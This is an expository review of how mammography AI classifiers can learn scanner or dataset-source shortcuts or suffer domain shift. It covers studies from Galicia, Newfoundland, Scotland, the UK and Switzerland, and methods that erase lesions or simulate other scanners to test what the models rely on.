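A network can learn the scanner as a shortcut only if the scanner varied in the training data and correlated with the label. If every training image came from one machine, that machine's effect on the images was the same in cancers and non-cancers, so it couldn't help separate them. The interpretation of a fall in performance therefore depends as much on the training data as on the test.

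| Training data | Test data | Likely cause of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One scanner only | A different scanner | Domain shift or different patients, but not a scanner shortcut |
| Several scanners, linked to the label | The same scanners, with the link removed or reversed | A scanner shortcut or different patients |
| Two models, one trained with the link and one without | The same exams for both models | A scanner shortcut, if only the first model does badly |
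| Unknown | A new hospital | Any of these |

Comparing two models on the same exams gives the clearest answer, as when Tsue and colleagues rebalanced the two countries.

The direction of the errors can also help distinguish a shortcut from domain shift. A shortcut should raise the scores of all exams from the source with the higher cancer prevalence in training, whether or not the women have cancer. Domain shift can raise or lower scores, and the training prevalences don't predict which.

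### A dataset in which the source gives away the label

*Analysis of Potential Biases on Mammography Datasets for Deep Learning Model Development* (Zufiria, López-Linares and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on 1,727 exams from the public health service in Galicia, Spain. Of these, 1,081 were negative screens and 646 were positive, meaning that radiologists sent the woman for further tests. The two groups differed in scanner, institution and age. Philips machines produced 271 of the negative exams and none of the positive ones.

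On 188 held-out exams from this collection, the network had an AUC of 0.997, which was suspiciously high for such a hard task. Zufiria and colleagues then requested new exams from screening units, with manufacturers and devices balanced between positives and negatives. On 156 of these, the AUC was 0.501, no better than chance. The network flagged only about 2 of the 31 positives and 4 of the 125 negatives, so it classified nearly every exam from the screening units as negative. This is the error we would expect if the network relied on an exam's source.

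The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the new positives may also have had subtler findings. Zufiria and colleagues did not train a model on the balanced exams alone, which would have shown how difficult those exams are. When they added balanced exams to the original training data, the AUC on the balanced test exams rose only to 0.658.

Other remedies worked less well. Standardising the brightness settings gave an AUC of 0.503, and varying the contrast and noise of the training images gave 0.525. Zufiria and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to identify the device from the cancer model's features, and the cancer model is trained to produce features that prevent this. The second network could no longer tell the devices apart, but the AUC on the balanced exams was only 0.551. They suspect that the model was also using patient characteristics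 that correlate with the label, such as age.

### The Newfoundland experiment

In many datasets one source supplies only positives, because hospitals find it easier to share proven abnormal cases than thousands of normal screens. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether adding such cases helps a screening model. They started with 5,997 exams from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, each labelled "normal" or "suspicious". They then added only abnormal cases, with biopsy results, from CMMD, the Chinese collection, and CBIS-DDSM, a US collection of scanned film mammograms, so all the normal exams came from the Canadian programme.

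The model used the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, a network already trained on mammograms. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the encoder's features. They rescaled every image's brightness to a fixed range, cropped the image to the breast, blanked the background and flipped right breasts to face left. They used 70% of patients for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

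| Training data | AUC on local test exams (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local only | 0.737 (0.686 to 0.785) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Local plus CMMD positives | 0.644 (0.582 to 0.703) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Local plus CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 (0.576 to 0.695) | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Local plus both | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.684) | 0.53 | 0.66 |

All three drops were statistically significant, but the paper acknowledges that the p-values are too small because the test treated the four views of an exam as independent. The paper also stresses that the loss grew as more sources were added, but the three lower AUCs are too close together, given their intervals, to establish a trend.

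The number of suspicious exams is uncertain because the paper gives both a prevalence of 1.29% and a count of 149 out of 5,997, which is 2.5%. The count seems more likely to be correct. By a standard approximation, an interval as narrow as the one for the local-only model requires about 130 positive test images. A test set containing a fifth of the 149 exams, with four views each, would have about 120, while a prevalence of 1.29% would give about 60.

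To explain the falls, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained the same kind of head to identify each exam's dataset instead of its diagnosis, and it reached an average AUC of 0.9998. They conclude that the added positives pushed the cancer model towards detecting the source of an image rather than disease. Such a shortcut was possible because every outside image in the training data was positive and a linear head could recognise outside images.

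However, the paper's other results don't fit this explanation. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also tested the models on mixed sets of local normal exams and positives from both local and outside sources. A model that had learned to recognize the source should do extremely well on these sets, because it would rank every outside positive above every local normal exam. The AUCs were only 0.653 with CMMD, 0.651 with CBIS-DDSM and 0.648 with both.

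The pair-counting rule behind the AUC paradox shows how large the discrepancy is. If a share *f* of the test positives comes from outside, then

AUC(mixed) = *f* × *A*(outside) + (1 − *f*) × *A*(local)

where *A*(outside) and *A*(local) are the AUCs for outside and local positives against the local normal exams. For the CMMD model *A*(local) was 0.644, and with a source shortcut *A*(outside) would be close to 1. The mixed AUC would then be about 0.82 if half the positives came from outside and about 0.96 if nine in ten did. CMMD has 1,775 patients, against 149 suspicious local exams, so nine in ten is realistic if most of its cases went in. To get 0.653, *f* would have to be about 0.025.

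The specificities also suggest that the model did not rely on the source of the images. Each training batch held 20 positives and 60 negatives, so a quarter of the local images in a batch were positive when all the data were local. If nine in ten positives came from outside, only about 3% of the local images would be positive. A model that recognised the source would learn to give local images much lower scores. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen for the local-only model, so specificity should then have risen towards 100% and sensitivity should have collapsed, but specificity hardly changed.

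None of the possible explanations is fully satisfying. The mixed test sets may have contained very few outside positives, which would explain the AUCs but not the specificities. Training may also have stopped too early. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest validation AUC, and if the validation exams were all local, this rule would favour a version that had not yet learned to recognise the source. But the source was so easy to recognise that a model should have begun to learn it even with brief training. An error in preparing or scoring the images is also possible.

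Two other explanations besides the shortcut also fail. If the head had learned to look for the large, obvious lesions of the outside collections and so become worse at finding subtle local ones, it should have recognised the outside positives in the mixed test sets, and the AUC should again have been high. Domain shift doesn't explain the result either, since the outside test cases came from the same collections as the outside training cases.

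Separate AUCs for outside and local positives, with a plot of scores by source, would show whether the model had learned the source. Without these results, the experiment is evidence that adding these cases made this model worse, but not that a shortcut was the reason. The dataset-naming result shows only that the features encode the source. A controlled test would also need normal exams from the outside sources, so that source no longer predicts the label, but CMMD and CBIS-DDSM have none.

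### One manufacturer in training, another in testing

Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained models on images from a single manufacturer, so the manufacturer could not be a shortcut. The images came from the UK screening programme, through the OPTIMAM database. All the women had normal screens, and the models had to detect high breast density rather than cancer. High density meant the top quarter of the study population, those with a volumetric density above 9.37% according to the commercial program Volpara.

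Hickman and colleagues trained one model on Hologic images, one on General Electric (GE) images and one on an equal mixture of Hologic, GE and Siemens images. Each training set included 2,169 women. The Hologic model had an AUC of 0.98 on Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. The GE model had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images but only 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two manufacturers.

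These falls are far too large to be chance variation between training runs. Hickman and colleagues trained five more Hologic models on separate groups of women, and their AUCs on the same Hologic test set ranged only from 0.974 to 0.982. Differences between the women are also unlikely to be the cause, at least for the Hologic and GE groups, which were similar in age and breast thickness. The best explanation is that the images differed from those the models were trained on. Hologic and Siemens detectors use selenium and 70-micrometre pixels, while GE's use caesium iodide and 100-micrometre pixels, which may be why the Hologic model performed better on Siemens images than on GE images. Each manufacturer also processes its images differently, and the study could not separate the effect of processing from that of the detector.

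The mixed model, trained on images from several manufacturers, did best overall, but the GE model did better on GE images. Unlike the others, the mixed model could have learned to use the manufacturer as a shortcut, because women imaged on Siemens scanners had denser breasts on average and their images were more likely to be labelled "dense". Training on images from several manufacturers therefore reduces domain shift but can create a shortcut unless the developer balances the labels within each manufacturer.

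The numbers probably don't apply to cancer detection. Density is judged from the brightness of the whole breast, which image processing changes directly, while a spiculated mass can also be recognized by its shape.

### Score thresholds in commercial systems

Developers train commercial cancer detectors on images from many sites and scanner manufacturers. The detectors often rank exams about as accurately at a new site, but their scores may be higher or lower overall, so using a fixed threshold would lead to far too many women being recalled, or too few.

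Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran Mia, a system from the company Kheiron, on 55,916 past screening exams from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia's training data included images from an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions. Its AUC was 0.95, yet at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with 5.0% in the actual service.

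The vendor used some of the local exams to set a higher threshold, which exposed another problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four machines, and each date matched an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates were between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate, sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same.

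The software changed on different dates on different machines, which makes this unusually good evidence of cause and effect. A change in the population would have had to coincide with the software change on each machine. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and detected 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, while the first reader recalled 5.4% and detected 86.1%. Hickman and colleagues cite the Scottish result as a reason to set thresholds for each software version.

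It is still unclear whether Mia had learned a shortcut. The scores may have risen only because the new software produced unfamiliar images. But if similar-looking images in Mia's training data were more often cancers, a shortcut would also have raised the scores. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the training data, broken down by machine, software and diagnosis.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Google's system. In a retrospective test on 115,973 women in the UK, the system recalled 10.9% of those imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. This comparison is weaker than the Scottish one because the two machines imaged different women.

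Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC per breast was 0.98 in both the retrospective and the live data, so the system still ranked cases as well as before. The human readers' results also changed, which suggests that the shift came partly from differences in the women screened and not only in the images.

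A new threshold may not be enough if the scores are also worse at distinguishing exams with cancer from those without. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial system ProFound AI, which scores each exam from 0 to 100, on 22,673 exams from a Swiss screening programme. According to an executive at iCAD, the system's maker, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Swiss programme also used Philips machines.

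| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exams | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all exams | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Exams flagged with one threshold for all (23) | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity with that threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for each device | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Exams flagged with that device's threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
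| Sensitivity with that device's threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The Philips scores remained about 10 points lower after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery. Separate thresholds reduced the share of exams flagged across the programme from 18.6% to 12.7% without lowering overall sensitivity.

Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on Philips images was poor even with a separate threshold, and that a programme may have to stop using the system on such a device. The evidence for this is thin, because the Philips group included only 35 cancers and the interval for its sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The Philips threshold also gave a higher specificity than the others, and the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, not far below the 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens. Blum and colleagues also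 chose the thresholds on the same exams they used to measure performance, which makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.

They suspect that the system had too little training on Philips images, which would be domain shift. It may instead have learned to treat a Philips image as a sign of no cancer. Every Philips exam in the Galician data was negative, and a network trained on such data could learn this shortcut. It too would give low scores to every Philips exam, including those with cancer. iCAD has not published enough about its training data to tell which happened.

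Sharma and Ng (2023) are more optimistic, concluding that AI has potential as an independent reader across screening programmes, equipment and countries. Ng worked for Kheiron, Mia's maker. Their conclusion is compatible with the Scottish result, because a system may rank exams well almost everywhere and still need a new threshold at each site.

### Exposure, compression and other settings

Even images from the same machine can differ, because the settings vary from woman to woman. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), by a team led by William Lotter, examined how the accuracy of AI models and radiologists related to seven factors: machine version, peak voltage, X-ray exposure delivered, relative exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness. It used 28,278 screening mammograms from 22,626 women, with 324 cancers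 diagnosed within a year.

The AI models were the top 11 entries in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a public competition, and an ensemble of those entries. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity were both 76.9%, while the radiologists had a sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 88.7%.

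After adjustment for several clinical factors, the largest differences associated with an acquisition setting were 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity. The ensemble's specificity was 4.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure. If that figure is in percentage points, it means about 45 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The radiologists' specificity did not clearly change with exposure. Higher compression force was associated with 1.3% lower specificity for the radiologists and no clear change for the ensemble.

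These settings were not assigned at random. Thick or dense breasts need more exposure, so exposure may partly reflect breast type, even after adjustment. The comparison with radiologists helps a little, because they read the same exams and would probably also have done worse on the high-exposure ones if those were simply harder. But some breasts may be hard for a network and not for a person, so the result doesn't prove that exposure itself changed the scores. It also doesn't show whether the models had learned exposure as a cue for cancer or were just less accurate on high-exposure images.

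The same ensemble had also fallen short of radiologists in an earlier test at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Its developers had trained it on data from women in western Washington state and validated it in Sweden. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* set the ensemble's thresholds to match the UCLA radiologists, who had a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 93.0%. The ensemble's sensitivity was 54.7% at the radiologists' specificity, and its specificity was 69.7% at their sensitivity. These results are good reason not to use the ensemble at UCLA unaltered, but the test can't identify the cause of the shortfall, because the patients, equipment and local practice may all have differed from those behind the training data.

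### Simulating the same breast on another scanner

The ideal experiment would image each woman on two scanners on the same day and compare the classifier's scores. That would expose healthy women to extra radiation, so researchers have tried to generate the second image instead. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use generated images to predict how a model will perform on a scanner before it is used there.

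Their generator is a neural network that learns to rebuild mammograms from a compressed code and the name of the scanner. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, describe the calculation for the same type of generator. An image *x* from scanner *s* is split as

*x* = μ(*z*, *s*) + σ(*z*, *s*) × ε

where *z* is the code for the image, μ is the generator's best reconstruction, σ is its expected error and ε is the pixel detail that the reconstruction missed. To simulate scanner *s*′, the generator keeps *z* and ε and changes only the scanner:

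*x*′ = μ(*z*, *s*′) + σ(*z*, *s*′) × ε

If the method works, *x*′ has the anatomy of the original breast and the look of the other scanner.

Stammel and colleagues trained nine classifiers (three network designs, three runs of each) to sort mammograms into the four BI-RADS density categories. The images came from EMBED, and every training image was from a Selenia Dimensions scanner. They measured how much the AUC changed both on simulated images from three other scanners and on real images from those scanners with the same mix of density categories. This gave 27 combinations of classifier and scanner.

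The simulated change went in the same direction as the real change in 96% of the combinations, and the correlation between the two was 0.69. But the real changes were mostly falls, so always predicting a fall would probably have got the direction right about as often. The 27 results also aren't independent, because the classifiers share designs and test images.

The size of the fall was harder to predict. Stammel and colleagues compared their method with simple edits to contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. This table gives the average error in the predicted change in AUC:

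| Target scanner | Simulated scanner images | Best simple edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The simulation was clearly better than a simple edit only for the Clearview. For the 2000D it was hardly better and seriously underestimated the fall in performance. It can't predict performance on a scanner nobody has used yet, because the generator was trained on images from all the target scanners, but it does avoid the need to label those images for the task.

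This experiment measures domain shift, because the classifiers were trained on images from a single scanner. The same images could in principle test for a shortcut. Researchers would vary the simulated scanner for a cancer model trained on several scanners, then check whether scores rise when an image resembles those from the scanner with more cancers in the training data. Repeating the test on a model trained with the same proportion of cancers from each scanner would show how much of the rise came from a learned association between scanner and cancer.

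However, the generator could make such a test misleading, because it learns whatever differs between images from two scanners, including differences between the women. If one scanner was used for more women with tumours, converting an image to look as if it came from that scanner might also make the tissue look more suspicious. A radiologist would have to check that the conversion leaves lesions unchanged.

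Roschewitz and colleagues used simulated images to extend contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar features to two versions of the same image. These versions are usually made by cropping the image or changing its contrast. Roschewitz and colleagues instead paired each real mammogram with a simulation of how it would look on a randomly chosen scanner, so that the network would learn to ignore differences between scanners.

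They trained on EMBED, where 90% of images came from one scanner, and then fitted simple density classifiers to the features. With about 2,200 labelled images, the AUC was higher than with ordinary contrastive learning by 3% on the Clearview, 1.3% on the Pristina and 0.7% on the Lorad Selenia. On VinDr-Mammo, an outside dataset from Vietnam, it was 4% to 6% higher with roughly 560 to 1,120 labels. The gains shrank as the number of labels grew. A control network trained on the same simulated images without the pairing improved less, so the extra images alone did not explain the benefit.

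The pairing also made the scanner harder to recognise. A classifier could identify the scanner with 85% accuracy from the ordinary network's features and 68% from the paired network's. Guessing among five scanners would give 20%, so much of the scanner information remained. The simulation was also imperfect, because the generated mammograms fooled a scanner classifier only 77% of the time.

These results make scanner pairing a promising remedy for domain shift in density classification, but no one has tested whether it would stop a cancer detector from using a shortcut. The simulated mammograms measured 224 by 192 pixels, about a seventh as many in each direction as Tsue and colleagues used, and fine calcifications would probably disappear at that size. Adversarial training in Galicia gives another reason for caution, since the model kept its bias even after its features no longer revealed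 the device.

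## Changing the image: removing the lesion or the tissue around it

A lesion is easier to edit than a scanner's signature because a radiologist can outline it. To test directly whether a classifier uses the lesion, researchers can erase it, leave every other pixel unchanged, and measure how far the classifier's score falls.

The fall in the score *s* is best measured in log odds, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which reverses the final sigmoid to recover the sum *w* · *h* + *b*. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 is 2.2 in log odds. Editing a patch of healthy tissue of the same size in the same image shows how much of the fall comes from the editing itself.

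If the score falls much further than in this control, it depends on the lesion. If it doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. For example, a model might give a high score whenever an image contains either a mass or a certain printed label. When an image has both, erasing the mass leaves the score high, even though the model would have used the mass if the label had been missing. A full test therefore also needs the opposite edit, which keeps the lesion and erases everything else. In this example the score would stay high, showing that the model can use the mass.

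### What to put in the lesion's place

The simplest edit is to cover the region with a black box, but real mammograms don't have black rectangles inside the breast, so the network never learned how to score one. The outline of the box can also reveal the correct label. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Mask of truth* with photographs of the back of the eye. They trained a glaucoma classifier on images with everything except the optic disc blacked out. Its AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0 when they slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of one class.

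Blurring avoids hard edges but removes only fine detail, so calcifications disappear while a large mass may remain as a soft bright patch. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) argue that blurring, noise and grey fill can all create tissue that looks implausible or even diseased. The classifier then scores an image unlike any it was trained on, and the score may change for that reason alone.

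Major and colleagues instead used inpainting, in which a second network fills the hole with plausible healthy tissue. An ordinary image filter computes a weighted sum of all the pixels in a small window. Their network uses partial convolutions, which include only the known pixels and rescale the sum to make up for the missing ones. Each layer fills the hole a little further in from its edge. They trained the network on healthy mammograms with up to 400 small holes cut in them.

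### Erasing masses from mammograms

Major and colleagues tested a classifier on 334 mammograms with masses and 778 healthy ones. Its AUC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 after they inpainted parts of the healthy images and 0.83 after they inpainted mass tissue. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020) used the same numbers of images in a follow-up, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, where the corresponding AUCs were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.86.

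Inpainting the masses lowered the AUC, while replacing healthy tissue had almost no effect, so the classifier did use the masses. But it kept most of its ability to separate the two groups after the masses were inpainted. If the masses had been its only evidence and the inpainting had removed them completely, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.50.

One possible reason is that the holes were placed at random, so parts of the masses may have remained. The tissue around a mass may also have shown real signs of disease. But a shortcut is just as plausible, because all the images with masses came from CBIS-DDSM and all the healthy ones came from DDSM. Curators had made CBIS-DDSM by selecting and reprocessing images from DDSM, the older collection, so any trace of the reprocessing would have predicted the label. Taking both groups from DDSM would have avoided this problem.

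Both papers also ran the test in reverse by searching for the smallest region whose replacement would lower the score. If the mass drives the score, this region should lie on it. Major and colleagues found compact regions, covering about 2% of the breast, and describe them as following the edges of masses, but the regions' centres were on average 137 pixels from the centre of the outlined mass, in images 576 pixels high. Lenis and colleagues' method found 45% of masses, even though they counted a mass as found if the overlap was small. Many of the regions that mattered most to the score were therefore outside the masses.

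Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) report a much larger effect in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a generator to make cancer images look negative. A classifier that had correctly flagged 44 cancer images called 42 of them negative after the edit. But this training may also have led the generator to change cues outside the tumour.

### Blurring inside and outside the outline

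Blurring is a poor way to erase a mass, but it can show whether a network relies on fine detail. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, gave ten radiologists the same 720 screening exams, each blurred to one of nine levels chosen at random. Five networks scored every exam at every level. Makino and colleagues then modelled the probability of a "cancer" call as

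σ(*b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν*)

where *b* depends on the type of lesion, *μ* on the exam and *ν* on the reader. The remaining term, *γ*, is the effect of a given level of blurring on a given type of lesion.

For microcalcifications, blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at separating malignant cases from the rest. For soft tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and distortions), it affected only the networks. This difference did not show up when the two types of lesion were analysed together.

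Makino and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on spurious detail in soft tissue lesions. When they trained new networks on blurred images, blurring no longer reduced the separation for these lesions, so the fine detail was unnecessary. That doesn't prove that the original networks used it as a sign of cancer. They hadn't been trained on blurred images, so blurring might have affected them simply by making the images different from their training data, as a new scanner would.

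The radiologists also outlined up to three suspicious regions per image, and Makino and colleagues blurred the area inside the outlines, the area outside them or the whole image. For microcalcifications, some of the detail that the networks used was outside the outlines. That detail might be spurious or a sign of disease that radiologists don't know about, and the experiment can't show which.

An outline that is too tight can also cut off signs of disease. Sourget and colleagues tested a chest X-ray classifier for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Its AUC was 0.86 with the lungs blacked out and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident who viewed images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 conditions, so the classifier seems to have used something a doctor would not. But the classifier's AUC was 0.91 when the visible area was a rectangle around the lungs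 instead of their exact shape. The fluid collects at the edge of the lung, where an exact outline may cut it off. In a mammogram, a tight outline could also remove the lines radiating from a spiculated mass.

### Replacing lesions with generated tissue

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, replaced lesions using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. They trained it only on BI-RADS 1 mammograms from VinDr-Mammo, so that it would learn what normal tissue looks like. To edit an abnormal mammogram, they took the radiologist's box around the lesion and generated new tissue inside it in 500 steps. Each step combines two images:

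*x*(next) = *M* ⊙ *x*(known) + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*(generated)

The mask *M* is 1 outside the box and 0 inside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The known image is the original with noise added to match the current step. The generator therefore has to fit the new tissue to the tissue around it.

A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which. Both kinds mostly scored 2 or 3 for realism, but the edited images scored slightly lower. The tissue inside the box mostly scored 3 or 4 for looking healthy, and real tissue again scored higher. The radiologist criticised the dataset for low contrast and cropped breasts, which may explain some of the low ratings. In a second study, six radiologists rated 100 edited images and found large replacements less convincing than small ones.

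The edited images were meant as training data. Garcia and colleagues added 1,410 of them, labelled healthy, to the training set and retrained four classifiers that separate abnormal from healthy mammograms. They tested the classifiers on unedited images.

| Classifier | AUC without edited images | AUC with edited images | Sensitivity at 80% specificity, without | Sensitivity at 80% specificity, with |
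| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 0.803 | 0.802 | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| ViT | 0.778 | 0.784 | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Mammo-CLIP | 0.846 | 0.848 | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| FPN-MIL | 0.841 | 0.840 | 73.2% | 74.5% |

The gains are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The largest reported gain was a rise in ConvNeXt's sensitivity from 63.5% to 68.1%, but specificity fell from 82.6% to 78.2%, so the classifier was mostly flagging more images.

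These results don't show whether the classifiers use the lesion. A matched-pair analysis, which compares the classifier's scores for each mammogram before and after the edit, would test that directly. Garcia and colleagues declined to do one because "its interpretation of what the classifier's learning is limited" when the images are generated. They don't elaborate, but a change in score would be hard to interpret because it could come from removing the lesion or from traces left by the generator.

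Retraining makes this worse because every generated image in the training set was labeled "healthy", so the classifier could learn to use the traces of editing as a shortcut. These traces may be easy to detect, since Garcia and colleagues edited the images at 512 by 512 pixels and then enlarged them to 1,520 by 912.

However, the classifiers trained without edited images could not have learned that shortcut. Garcia and colleagues could have scored those classifiers on each pair and, as a control, had the generator refill a same-sized box of healthy tissue. The analysis is still worth doing with this control.

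### The opposite breast as the healthy reference

Radiologists compare the two breasts because a lesion in one rarely has a counterpart in the same place in the other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Bilateral Asymmetry Guided Counterfactual Generating Network for Mammogram Classification*, used the opposite breast to estimate what the affected one would look like without its lesion. The two images don't line up pixel by pixel, so they edited the network's features instead of the image. They first give the features of the affected breast, *H*(T), the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the features of the opposite breast, *H*(R):

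σ(*H*(R)) × (*H*(T) − μ(*H*(T))) / σ(*H*(T)) + μ(*H*(R))

A generator blends the result with the original features. Wang and colleagues trained it to match the opposite breast's features in the suspected lesion area and the original features elsewhere. Subtracting the generator's output from the original features should isolate the lesion. Their classifier separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.911 on INbreast and 0.781 on a private dataset.

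Unlike Garcia and colleagues' method, this one needs no lesion outlines, and it uses the woman's own tissue as the reference. But it produces no image for a radiologist to check, and it may fail if both breasts have lesions or if they are naturally asymmetrical.

The subtraction could also reduce shortcut learning. Both breasts are normally imaged on the same machine on the same day, so much of the scanner's effect should cancel out. Wang and colleagues don't test this, and their classifier also receives the original features, so it could still use them to identify the scanner. Giving the classifier only the difference would protect better against this shortcut.

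### Tissue that carries real information

A score that stays high without a visible lesion may still reflect the woman's risk of cancer. In *Decoupling Inherent Risk and Early Cancer Signs in Image-based Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Liu, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) tried to separate risk from early detection by training three networks on different images from a Swedish screening cohort. The inherent-risk model's positive images were taken more than a year before diagnosis or showed the opposite breast. The cancer-signs model's positive images showed the affected breast in the last year before diagnosis. The conflated model used both sets of positive images.

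| AUC by time to diagnosis | 31 days to 1 year | Over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent-risk model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Cancer-signs model | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Conflated model | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Breast density alone | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The inherent-risk model did equally well at every interval before diagnosis, as one would expect if it relied on a stable property of the tissue. The cancer-signs model did better in the last year before diagnosis and worse earlier. Liu and colleagues say the conflated model was worse than the specialised models in both the short and long term, but the table supports this only for the long term. Within a year of diagnosis, the conflated model matched the cancer-signs model.

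If a model's score conflates long-term risk with signs of an existing tumour, a doctor may read a high score as long-term risk and recommend prevention when the image already shows those signs.

An AUC of 0.62 doesn't prove that the inherent-risk model learned biology. Liu and colleagues sampled the cancer-free women at random, without matching them by age or scanner to the women diagnosed with cancer. The model could therefore have used differences between scanners, which, unlike age, aren't a risk factor. Some of the images taken more than a year before diagnosis may also have contained a small visible tumour.

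A high score without a visible lesion could be early detection, a risk signal or a shortcut, and each should produce a different pattern:

| Explanation | Affected and opposite breast | Earlier exams of the same woman | At another hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early detection | Affected breast scores higher | Score rises towards diagnosis | Pattern persists |
| Risk signal | Similar scores | Score is fairly steady | Pattern persists |
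| Scanner or hospital shortcut | Similar scores | Score changes with the machine | Pattern may vanish |

No single test is enough to show what the model is using. Comparing the two breasts can't distinguish a sign of general cancer risk from a scanner shortcut, and a clip from an old biopsy could raise the score of one breast, as an early tumour would. After a cancer is diagnosed, researchers can take an earlier exam and replace the tissue where the cancer later appeared. The score should fall if the model had detected an early tumour there, but not if it had estimated the woman's general risk.

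*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* offers a small piece of evidence from Japan. A commercial system had an AUC of 0.897 on 676 breasts, 127 of them with cancer. Without 10 cancers that were not visible on the mammogram, the AUC was 0.930. Both figures use the same 549 breasts without cancer, so the AUC for the 10 invisible cancers, *A*, follows from

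127 × 0.897 = 117 × 0.930 + 10 × *A*

which gives *A* ≈ 0.51. The system ranked the invisible cancers no better than chance. A strong shortcut shared by all the cancer exams would have raised their scores too, and so would a strong risk signal. Ten cancers are too few to rule out a weak effect, such as the 0.62 in the Swedish data.

### Errors on outlined regions

Breast density affects how easily a lesion can be seen and varies with age and race, so a difference in error rates between groups can have several causes. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using small patches of mammograms from EMBED.

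Woo and colleagues took positive patches from regions that radiologists had outlined in BI-RADS 0 exams, and negative patches from normal tissue, matched by size, position and overall brightness. They also chose women for the negative group who were similar in race and breast density to those in the positive group. The classifier had an AUC of 0.975 on 13,390 test patches, so the outlined regions contain plenty of usable evidence. But the task was to recognise what a radiologist had found suspicious, and only 175 of the test patches were from cancers.

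To deal with the overlapping factors, Woo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the form

log odds of an error = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × density + *β*₂ × race + *β*₃ × age + …

in which each coefficient gives the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. The model for missed lesions also included the type of finding and the biopsy result.

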